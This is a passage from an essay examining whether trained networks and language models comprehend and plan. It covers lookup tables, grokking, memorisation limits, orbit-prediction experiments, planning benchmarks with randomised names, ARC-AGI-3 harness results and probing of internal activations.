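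Nobody could build this lookup-table machine, though. If the other person can choose among ten sensible remarks at each of 100 turns, the table must cover 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that keeps giving good replies in new conversations must be using regularities of some kind. Its replies are therefore evidence against pure storage, but they don't show which regularities it uses.

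### Short rules that are wrong

Comprehension requires some compression, because a system that can't compress its data at all can only list it. But compression isn't sufficient. Suppose someone has seen 1,000 of the 12,769 pairs, and in all of them the sum happened to be below 113. Listing those answers takes about 6,800 bits. The rule "Add the numbers." takes 128 bits and gets all of them right, so it compresses this sample even better than the correct rule does. Yet it fails on every pair with a sum of 113 or more, about half of the table.

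Trained networks often find shortcuts. An image classifier may rely on the background of a photo because, in its training data, the background usually goes with the object it is supposed to recognise. That regularity is real, but the classifier learns little about the object from it.

The philosopher David Freeborn tries to rule out both lookup tables and shortcuts in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He proposes that a system understands a property of something to the extent that it meets four criteria:

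- It contains an internal model that is adequate for some aspect of the thing.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to the thing itself.
- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn suggests checking the second criterion by changing features that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the predictions change. If a classifier recognises a cow in a meadow but not on a beach, it was probably relying on the meadow.

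Even the truck model, with its single parameter *w*, can meet these criteria if it is trained on trips of many different lengths. The parameter tracks how slow the truck is, and the model multiplies it by the distance in hundreds of kilometres to get the hours. By this standard, the model understands how long this truck takes, to a very small degree. Freeborn would presumably accept this result, since he means his account to be minimal. But a defender of premise 2 can fairly reply that she never meant to deny that machines have this much comprehension. If comprehension is a matter of degree, knowing that a machine has some of it tells us little, and we need to know how deep and how general its model is.

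### A network that outgrew its table

Researchers have watched a network go from storing answers to computing them. In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that if training continued long after a network had mastered its training examples, it could suddenly become good at new ones too. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Freeborn ran his own version of the experiment on addition modulo 113. He trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on 60% of the possible pairs of numbers, or about 7,660. He entered each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network soon answered nearly all of its training pairs correctly. Its accuracy on the 5,100 or so withheld pairs stayed low for a long time, then rose sharply until it was nearly perfect. A lookup table of the training pairs would not have helped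 with the withheld ones.

Nanda and colleagues had analysed a similar network in 2023 and found that it had learned to turn addition into rotation. If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, each number *a* corresponds to *a*/113 of a full turn. Rotating by 110/113 and then by 5/113 makes 115/113 of a turn, which ends at the same point as 2/113, so completing a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113. Nobody wrote this method into the network or showed it a circle.

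Freeborn found signs of the same kind of order in his network. He broke down its scores for all the pairs into waves of different frequencies. A memorised table should need a broad mixture of frequencies, but his network's scores depended mainly on a few.

Training found the simple method, but people made an important contribution by including weight decay, a rule that penalises large parameters and so favours simpler solutions. According to Freeborn, a network trained without it goes on memorising indefinitely. The result is also narrow, since nothing suggests that the network could do any other arithmetic.

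The network is, however, much longer than the table it replaced. By the dimensions Freeborn gives, it has roughly 400,000 parameters, which take up about 13 million bits at the usual 32 bits each, compared with 87,000 for the table. If *L*(*H*) meant the size of the file, the network would fail the description-length test by a wide margin. The test makes sense only if *L*(*H*) is the length of the shortest description of what the network computes, and no general method can find that. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence instead, such as success on withheld cases and an analysis of the network's inner workings. Both kinds of evidence were unusually clear for this network and are much less clear for a large language model.

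### How much a language model can store

Language models have certainly memorised parts of the internet, and people often say they have done nothing more. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce more of their training data word for word when they are larger, when the text appeared more often in that data, and when the prompt is longer.

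In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) asked how much a model can store in total. This is hard to measure with ordinary text, because a model that predicts a sentence well may have stored the sentence or may have learned English. They therefore trained models on random data, which contain no regularities to learn, so anything a model retained about the data had to be stored. The amount stored stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models in the GPT family. At that rate, the largest model they trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, could hold about 675 megabytes.

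They also trained models on varying amounts of ordinary text. The models memorised until they were full. With still more text, they began to generalise and retained less information about the particular texts they had seen. This suggests that a shortage of space can push a network towards general rules. But it can't be the only cause. If the figure of 3.6 bits also holds for Freeborn's network, that network could have stored its training answers more than twenty times over, and it still switched to a rule. Weight decay presumably caused that switch.

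Storage and generalisation occur side by side, so we can't infer one from the absence of the other. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) accepts that the models compress their training data and sometimes repeat it verbatim, but he rejects the conclusion that everything they produce is copied. He recommends checking whether a given output appears in the training data. The capacity to memorise proves little by itself. Freeborn cites 2017 experiments in which networks memorised completely random labels, while networks of the same design generalised well when the labels were real.

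### Orbits without gravity

A network with too little room to store its data must have learned some regularities, but they may not be the ones a scientist would hope for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler would also learn Newton's law of gravity.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and turned the positions of the planets into 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each token from the ones before it. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

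The network can't have done this by storing the orbits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 390 million bits, or a fiftieth of a bit for each token in its training data. Recording a single coordinate takes almost 13 bits, because each coordinate was one of about 7,000 possible values.

Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output this force. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's.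 In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three didn't include the distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a grasp of the underlying law, but weaker evidence that the network comprehended nothing. Kepler would have failed the same test, because he didn't know the law of gravity either. Queloz and Beckmann place him between Brahe and Newton, with an understanding of the planets that was real but shallower than Newton's, and the network might belong near him.

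Another experiment is evidence against the network having even Kepler's grasp of orbits. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small tasks in which the right output was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When they trained the network on these tasks, it often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in very similar ones. Someone with Kepler's grasp should at least have been able to use the positions and velocities.

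Part of the test may be unfair. The force depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier star, so a record of positions contains hardly any information about it. The comparison model received the masses directly. But this doesn't explain why some formulas leave out the distance, which anyone can calculate from the positions.

A simpler experiment suggests that the network might instead have learned only as much as it needed to predict the next move. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on sequences of moves along a line with five positions. Each move was a step left, a step right or a pause, and stepping off either end was illegal. Each network's top prediction was always a legal move. They then trained the networks on new tasks in which the answer depended only on the current position, and checked whether the networks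 treated two routes to the same position alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48. The networks tended to lump together positions that allow the same moves, such as the three in the middle. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a network that reconstructed the board incorrectly often still had the right set of legal moves.

These results concern the information a network readily reuses, which may be less than it contains. A network that never steps off the end of the line must keep track of where it is, since all the middle positions allow the same moves. It therefore has the information, but a small amount of further training on a new task doesn't get it to use that information properly.

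### What people have to build in

It was unclear at first why the orbit network failed to find gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to inductive biases, the tendencies that make a learning system favour some solutions over others. An earlier result cited by Vafa and colleagues supports this explanation. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a different kind of network, trained it on orbits and recovered the law of gravity.

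Freeborn found something similar with Brahe's own observations of Mars. He trained one system to draw a curve through the planet's positions in the sky over time. It filled the gaps between observations well, but it had no representation of an orbit. He built into a second system the assumption that Mars follows an ellipse around the sun, and left the details to training. This system arrived at a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity, which measures how far the ellipse is from a circle, of 0.096. The modern values are about 687 days and 0.093.

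Freeborn admits that he gave the Mars system much of Kepler's insight in advance. A defender of the argument will reasonably see this as Samuel's point again, since the comprehension that came out was largely what a person had put in. That description fits the addition network much less well, because weight decay favors simple solutions in general and has nothing to do with circles or remainders. Kepler didn't start from nothing either, since he searched only among simple geometrical curves. It is therefore fairer to compare how much a person and a machine each need to start with. For planetary motion, the networks so far seem to need more.

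### From brittleness to lack of understanding

The orbit network did very well on the task it was trained for and badly on a closely related one. Many researchers take this kind of brittleness as a sign that a system doesn't comprehend. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer wrote in 2023 that the unpredictable errors of AI systems and their failure to generalise robustly are "key indicators of their lack of understanding".

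Queloz and Beckmann think that people care about understanding largely because it lets them tell whose competence will hold up in unfamiliar conditions. Two students may get the same marks in an exam, one by memorizing the answers and the other by learning the subject, but only the second is likely to cope with a new kind of problem. Researchers rely on the same idea when they replace the names in a planning task with random strings.

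However, how much a failure shows depends on what caused it. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, could predict that the person would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model no longer got the person's belief right. Ullman concluded that such models probably couldn't track what others believe. But other researchers later found that many of these errors disappeared when the text stated that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag, so the models had more trouble working out what the person could see than what the person would believe.

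The critics were right that a high score on the original test had hidden a serious gap, but they were wrong about where the gap was. It could be located because the errors followed a pattern. Queloz and Beckmann count this as a mark of understanding, because someone with a faulty model makes mistakes that follow from the fault, whereas someone with no model fails erratically.

Freeborn concludes that trained networks often have real understanding, but in fragments. He calls this the fractured understanding hypothesis. A network's success may come from many patches, each reliable for some range of inputs, with no general principle connecting them. A small, irrelevant change to an input can then move it from one patch to another and abruptly change the output. His example is arithmetic in language models, where researchers found a "bag of heuristics" that each work for some numbers, rather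 than memorised sums or a general method of adding.

He attributes this to training, which improves a network in small steps and so tends to reach a good enough patchwork before a single principle. Once errors are rare, there is little pressure to reorganise the network. The addition network did learn a single principle, because weight decay kept up the pressure and there was a simple rule to find.

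Almost any mixture of successes and failures will fit the hypothesis, which is a weakness. It becomes testable when combined with Freeborn's explanation, which predicts that networks will be less fragmented if training favours simplicity more strongly or if the subject has simpler rules. His addition network and the language models differ as predicted, but they differ in so many other ways that comparing them is hardly a test.

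People's understanding is patchy too. Freeborn points out that a physicist who is good at catching balls would probably miss them on the moon, even though she knows Newton's laws. Nobody concludes that she has no idea how balls move. Brittleness shows that a system's comprehension is limited, but a defender of the argument needs more evidence to establish that it comprehends nothing. The defender could instead claim that machines lack *human-level* comprehension, meaning a grasp that is as robust as a person's in every area. The evidence from the orbit network fits that claim well, but it is again less plausible that planning requires meeting such a demanding standard.

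A person who understands something can usually explain it, and we rely on this when we choose a doctor or a teacher. Queloz and Beckmann argue that human understanding takes the form of a few clear principles partly because people have to demonstrate it to others and pass it on. A network trained for accurate prediction doesn't have to do either, so they expect its understanding to be "opaque", meaning that it predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. If they are right, the failure to extract a neat theory from a network is poor evidence that it has no model.

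### What Searle would still reject

All of these accounts define comprehension by structure, prediction and economy of description. Searle would say that a program can satisfy them all and still understand nothing. He could run the addition network by hand in his Chinese Room. Its method, which uses rotations, would give him the right answers for pairs that weren't in the training data, but he would have no idea that he was adding.

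Freeborn's account allows for the systems reply. It also allows a model to be about something without conscious awareness, provided that changes in the thing reliably correlate with changes in the model and the system can use that correlation.

Searle's best target here would be the bridge principles. The addition network produces a score for each of 113 outputs, and a person decided that one of those outputs stands for the number 2. Searle made the same complaint about pocket calculators. Freeborn tries to limit this objection by requiring that the bridge principles run automatically and be fixed before the system is used. That stops anyone from reinterpreting the outputs afterwards to make them come out right, but a person still has to set up the links. The objection has less force when the link is physical, as it is for the robot with a weight sensor in its truck.

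Searle would no doubt say that a weight sensor doesn't understand anything either, and the experiments could not prove him wrong. Lin suggests describing what the models can do in functional terms and treating whether they have human-like minds as a separate question. One can reserve the word "comprehension" for conscious beings, but consciousness can't be what set Kepler apart from Brahe and the stenographer, because all three were conscious. Kepler had a model he could use to predict where the planets would be next, and experiments can help determine whether a machine has something like that.

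## Do language models make plans or recall them?

A language model asked to plan a house move will probably produce a sensible list of steps. It may have worked out which steps must come before others, or it may have produced something close to the many moving checklists in its training data. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models on their own can neither plan nor check a plan, and that what looks like planning is more likely "approximate retrieval" from training data.

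If language models recall plans rather than make them, their plans aren't novel in the sense that matters here, even though no programmer wrote them. This would be better evidence for the argument than anything about consciousness, because it concerns what the machines do.

### The claim that models only retrieve plans

Kambhampati and colleagues divide planning into two parts. A planner has to know which actions are available, what they require and what they change. It also has to combine the actions so that they don't interfere with each other. They accept that models have a great deal of rough knowledge about actions but deny that models can assemble it into a plan.

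A wedding plan illustrates the difference. A model can easily list a venue, invitations, a caterer and a band, and the list will seem fine until someone tries to carry it out. But the couple can't choose a room until they know how many guests are coming, they won't know that until people reply, and they can't send invitations without the venue's address. Kambhampati and colleagues thought that many reports of language models planning came from tasks whose steps don't depend on each other in this way, or from experiments in which people kept prompting the model until it had fixed its mistakes.

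Kambhampati and colleagues also argued from the time a model takes to answer. A model takes about as long to produce a token for a hard question as for an easy one. For some questions, such as whether a statement follows from a set of axioms, nobody can say in advance how long it will take to find the answer, so a system that answers "yes" or "no" after a fixed amount of work can't in general be reasoning its way there. This is right about a single token, but a model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning before it answers has done ten thousand times as much work, and it can write more when the problem is harder. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that the written reasoning in effect changes the question. In a sense it does, but someone doing long division on paper also changes the question with the notes she writes, and she is still doing the division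 herself.

They proposed letting a model suggest plans and having a separate program check them against an exact description of the task. The program sends any errors it finds back to the model, which tries again. Any guarantee that the final plan works comes from the checking program.

### A puzzle with three blocks

Much of their evidence came from PlanBench, a set of planning tasks that includes a puzzle called Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, a hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it. There are four actions, and each of them also makes the facts it requires false:

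| Action | Requires | Makes true |
|---|---|---|
| pick up *x* | *x* is on the table, *x* is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds *x* |
| put down *x* | the hand holds *x* | *x* is on the table, *x* is clear, the hand is empty |
| stack *x* on *y* | the hand holds *x*, *y* is clear | *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear, the hand is empty |
| unstack *x* from *y* | *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds *x*, *y* is clear |

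Suppose blocks A and B are on the table and C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

The two halves of the goal, A on B and B on C, interfere with each other. If you clear A and put it on B first, you have to take it off again before you can move B onto C. If you put B on C first, A ends up underneath both. The solution is to unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A and stack A on B.

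Now replace every name with a random string. The blocks A, B and C become *q7*, *m2* and *z4*, and the rules look like this:

| Action | Requires | Makes true |
|---|---|---|
| *vek x* | *sib x*, *ruv x*, *hafe* | *kelb x* |
| *tolm x* | *kelb x* | *sib x*, *ruv x*, *hafe* |
| *wuz x y* | *kelb x*, *ruv y* | *dosk x y*, *ruv x*, *hafe* |
| *jarn x y* | *dosk x y*, *ruv x*, *hafe* | *kelb x*, *ruv y* |

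At the start, the facts are *dosk z4 q7*, *sib q7*, *sib m2*, *ruv z4*, *ruv m2* and *hafe*. The goal is *dosk q7 m2* and *dosk m2 z4*.

You can still solve this by working backwards. Only *wuz* produces a *dosk* fact, and *wuz q7 m2* requires *kelb q7*. *Vek q7* would produce that, but it requires *ruv q7*, which isn't true yet. *Jarn z4 q7* would make it true. Continuing gives *jarn z4 q7*, *tolm z4*, *vek m2*, *wuz m2 z4*, *vek q7*, *wuz q7 m2*, which matches the earlier solution step for step.

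The disguised version is exactly as easy as the original for a conventional planner, which never uses the meanings of the names. A system that depends on having read about blocks and towers loses its main source of help. So a model that does much worse on disguised tasks was relying on the names. It may not have been retrieving whole plans, though, because names carry useful information about how things behave, and most people would find the second table harder too. A good result on disguised tasks isn't conclusive either, because the model may have recognised the puzzle behind the strange words, as any reader who has just seen the first table will have done.

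### The results up to 2024

Language models did poorly on early planning tests. Kambhampati and colleagues gave them 600 Blocksworld tasks in ordinary English, without a worked example. GPT-4 solved 210 and Claude 3 Opus, the best model on this test, solved 356. When the researchers disguised the tasks with misleading words, GPT-4 solved one of the 600 and Claude 3 Opus solved none. GPT-4 solved 26 of the disguised tasks when it was given one worked example.

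These were small problems. Corrêa and colleagues note that PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. A model that can build towers when the task calls them towers, but almost never when the same task is described in other words, does seem to be using something other than the logic of the task. In 2024, approximate retrieval was a reasonable explanation.

The evidence on checking plans was more mixed. Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was as bad at checking solutions as at finding them when asked to colour connected points so that no two neighbours matched. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

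But Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a different result with models from October 2024. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), they had a model write a plan, then check, action by action, whether each action's requirements held and work out the state that followed. If the model found a mistake, it tried again with its failed plan and criticism as context. The model got no feedback from an outside program. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld tasks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 68% to 89.5%. A smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, didn't improve on Blocksworld.

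People told the models how to check a plan, so a defender of the argument can say that some of the skill came from the prompt. But nobody told the models which plans were wrong. The result shows that at least some models could check plans well enough to improve them, which Kambhampati and colleagues had said models couldn't do.

### A harder test for newer models

In a study first posted in November 2025, Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test. They took eight kinds of task, or domains, from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. In other domains, the planner had to take an elevator's passengers to their floors, coordinate planetary rovers, or serve sandwiches to children with allergies.

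Each model had one attempt at each of the 360 tasks and could not use tools. Its prompt contained the formal description of the task, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. In a second round, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
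|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (conventional) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu could partly be luck, since it had only one attempt per task, but luck can't explain the change from earlier models. GPT-4.1 still fits Kambhampati and colleagues' description, because it solved a few tasks with ordinary names and none with random names. With random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved about 41% fewer tasks and GPT-5 about 26% fewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer.

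Several models also produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps in the elevator domain. To have an even chance of getting all 1,729 steps right, a system must average fewer than one mistake in about 2,500 steps. The models could not have copied such a plan from the internet, because the task didn't exist until the study.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. We would expect this from a system that had to work out something it could otherwise partly take for granted. The extra reasoning also weakens the argument from timing, because the model did spend longer on the version that was harder for it.

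### The domains that Gemini didn't recognise

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often recognised a puzzle even when the names in it had been replaced with random strings. Given a grid with things to push, for example, it would identify Sokoban, a well-known game about moving boxes around a warehouse. It also regularly recognised Blocksworld, the delivery domain and one about painting floor tiles. For these four, the random names may have done little more than add a translation step, after which the model could use whatever it had read about the puzzle.

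Gemini never identified the other four domains, so they are the best test of whether it can plan without recognising the domain. On these, it solved 141 of 180 tasks with ordinary names and 134 with random ones. Scorpion Maidu solved 129 of the same tasks and DecStar solved 142. On the four domains it recognised, Gemini also solved seven fewer tasks with random names, 97 instead of 104. If its success had depended mainly on remembering the domain, random names should have lowered its total much more on the domains it didn't recognise.

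This evidence has gaps. A model might recognise a domain without mentioning it. The four domains also come from a public competition, so their descriptions and some solutions could well be in the training data. And the models did best where repeating a short routine solves the whole task. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every conventional planner on the sandwich-serving tasks, but it solved only 16 of the 45 rover tasks with ordinary names, while LAMA solved 34.

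The models surely do recall routines, as a defender of the argument might conclude, but they can still plan how to apply them to new problems. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up, a standard method that was probably in its training data. The method doesn't specify which block to move next in a particular arrangement, so the model has to work that out and keep track of what it has already moved, for hundreds of steps.

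Corrêa and colleagues add two limits that have little to do with recall. They accepted any valid plan, however roundabout, and didn't test for the shortest plan, which they think conventional planners remain far better at finding. They also note that the conventional planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, often for a few seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. This difference is a strong reason not to use a language model for tasks such as scheduling elevators, but it has no bearing on whether the model plans.

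### A corridor that is too long

Other researchers have found failures that are hard to reconcile with this account. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to its simplest form. The map is a straight corridor with the player at one end, a marked square at the other and one box in between. The player only has to walk in one direction to push the box onto the square.

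The test used corridors of 20 lengths, from 5 to 100, each in four orientations. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B each attempted every map eight times. The models did well on short corridors, but their accuracy fell sharply once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves, and they failed completely on the longest corridors. Some repeated the same thought until they ran out of tokens. Others moved the player onto the marked square as if the box weren't there.

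A corridor requires no search, so something else must make it difficult. Monti and colleagues mainly blame counting. The models received the map as rows of typed symbols and had to count the squares. If a model has a 3% chance of losing count at each square, it gets a 10-square corridor right about 74% of the time, a 25-square corridor 47% and a 100-square corridor 5%.

A second experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the puzzle in a formal language, and a conventional planner then solved it. This helped only modestly, because the model often described a corridor of the wrong length.

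Monti and colleagues haven't shown that the limit is built into the models' design, though they suspect it is. GPT-5 and the Gemini models handled much longer plans when Corrêa and colleagues gave them a list of facts instead of a drawing. The models in the corridor test failed at reading the map and keeping count, and they weren't the strongest available. Monti and colleagues call the corridors a sanity check whose results may not apply to richer tasks.

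Still, the failure should worry anyone who wants to rely on these plans. A person who could rearrange hundreds of blocks wouldn't get lost in a corridor. The failure looks like another case of what Freeborn calls fractured understanding.

### Changing only the names

Tasks with ordinary names and tasks with disguised names are hard to compare because they often differ in other ways. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) addressed this in their October study, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. In 40 small Blocksworld tasks, they replaced a quarter, then half, three quarters and finally all of the names of actions and facts with meaningless ones. Each task kept the same structure, including the length of its shortest solution, so only the names could explain a change in the results.

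Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, solved 27 of the 40 tasks with ordinary names. As the share of meaningless names rose, it solved 25, then 19, 15 and finally 16. It never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed or impossible actions.

The design is clean and confirms that names matter to this model, but 40 tasks is a small sample, and the margins of error for the first and last results overlap slightly. In another part of the study, on separately generated tasks, the same model solved 12 of 40 ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 14 of 40 disguised ones, so the names made no clear difference. Debnath and colleagues say they can't explain this pattern.

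Even with familiar names, none of the four open models they tried solved any of 40 tasks about trucks and packages. They didn't test any of the leading commercial models, so their study can't contradict the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Together, the two studies suggest that some models depend on familiar names, but that the best ones largely no longer do.

### Games without instructions

All of these tasks come with a full description of the rules, but in ordinary life a planner often has to discover them first. The AI researcher François Chollet has long argued that tests should measure how efficiently a system learns something new, and he created a series of puzzles to measure this. The latest set, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small video games.

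The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There is no text, and nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept the other 110 back. Its designers used the idea of description length to make sure the games were different. They looked for a single program that could play two of the games, and if it was less than half as long as two separate programs put together, they treated the games as too similar.

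The foundation scores each level a system completes by dividing the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the system used, and squaring the result. A system that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%, so trying things at random until something works is nearly useless.

The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

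In the spring of 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same standard set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both of Astra's scores are for 55 of the unpublished games.

### Why one model has two scores

Under the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and summarises the record when it gets too long.

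OpenAI explained in July that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

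Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. But the headline overstates the harness's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar help with its memory, even on the public games, which the foundation designed to be easier. Most of the remaining difference must come from the model.

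A defender could object that the harness is another way for people to supply what the model appears to work out, and some harnesses do this. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that people had built with a few of the games in mind. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another, presumably because of the strategies people had supplied. But a harness that only preserves the model's earlier reasoning contains no strategy for any game. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly, but we wouldn't conclude that her memory normally does her planning for her.

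### Whether Astra had seen the games before

A high score on the published games would be weak evidence of planning, because the games have been on the internet since the spring. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns of this in its own near-perfect results on them. The unpublished games are a better test, although the foundation acknowledges a small risk that they will leak whenever it runs a company's model on them.

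Companies could also have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. One Gemini model referred to the colours used in those puzzles, although its prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned the puzzles. If Astra were trained this way, its score would exaggerate how well it handles unfamiliar games. But training on similar games doesn't supply the solution to a new one.

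The low scores in the spring may have been misleading as well. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games to use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, completed every level of all five. The rewritten games weren't exact copies, since some of the puzzles are spatial by nature. Even so, the result suggests that the models' difficulty came partly from the grids rather than from having to discover rules and plan.

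Astra's notes are more informative than its score. Using a shorthand it had devised for the game, it wrote down what each control did, where everything was, and what changes it meant to make, in order. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to deal with combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The system was choosing a sequence of actions based on where it expected them to lead, then checking whether it was right. With its memory preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

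It is less clear that Astra set its own goals, though the foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests. The standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. Astra has to work out for itself what counts as winning, but people gave it the goal of winning. The games therefore show a machine finding subgoals and making plans absent from its training data, but they don't show that it has ultimate goals of its own.

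ARC Prize points out that the games follow fixed rules, have definite endings and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 before bonuses.

### Planning with meaningless words

Approximate retrieval explained the results of 2024 well, but it doesn't explain how a system produces a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a newly made task, or wins a game whose rules it had to discover. If "retrieval" is extended to cover methods and habits of reasoning as well as plans, then most human planners are only retrieving too.

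None of this would persuade Searle, who allowed from the start that a program could give answers as good as a person's. The tests with random names closely resemble his Chinese Room. Someone who solves the puzzle about *wuz* and *kelb* from the second table alone is in the same situation as Searle in the room. She follows rules for strings that mean nothing to her and doesn't know that she is building a tower.

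A person taking such a test is conscious, but not of what the words stand for, because the researchers deliberately removed that information. A perfect score wouldn't show that she was conscious of their meaning, so it can't show that a model is. It does show that one can plan without that awareness.

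## Are there plans inside trained networks?

A valid plan for a new task is good evidence that something worked it out, but the plan alone doesn't show how. A chess player may find a strong move by looking ahead, or because the position resembles others in which that kind of move tends to win. A network could learn to attack two pieces at once with a knight purely by recognizing how the pieces are arranged. We know AlphaGo looks ahead because people wrote a search that compares future positions. To find out whether a network without such a search looks ahead, researchers have to examine its internal computations.

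*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To test for this, researchers have to find information about later steps in the network's internal activity, and then show that changing that information changes the network's behaviour.

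### Reading a network and altering it

Suppose a small network drives a truck to an island, either over a bridge or by ferry. Ferry passengers have to buy a ticket before they leave town. The network's internal activity consists of two numbers, *u* and *v*. When the truck is going to take the ferry, *u* is 2 and *v* is 5. When it is going to take the bridge, *u* is −1 and *v* is −4.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a network's activity. Here, a probe could learn from past trips that a positive *v* means the ferry, then predict the route before the truck sets off. It could do the same with *u*.

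But the network may not use both numbers. Suppose it buys a ticket whenever 2*u* + 0*v* is above zero. Researchers can test which numbers it uses with activation patching, in which they replace part of the activity in one run with activity from another and see whether the output changes. On a ferry day the total is 4, so the network buys a ticket. Replacing *v* with −4, its value on a bridge day, leaves the total at 4. Replacing *u* with −1, its value on a bridge day, lowers the total to −2, and the truck leaves without a ticket. The network therefore uses only *u*, although a probe can read the route from either number.

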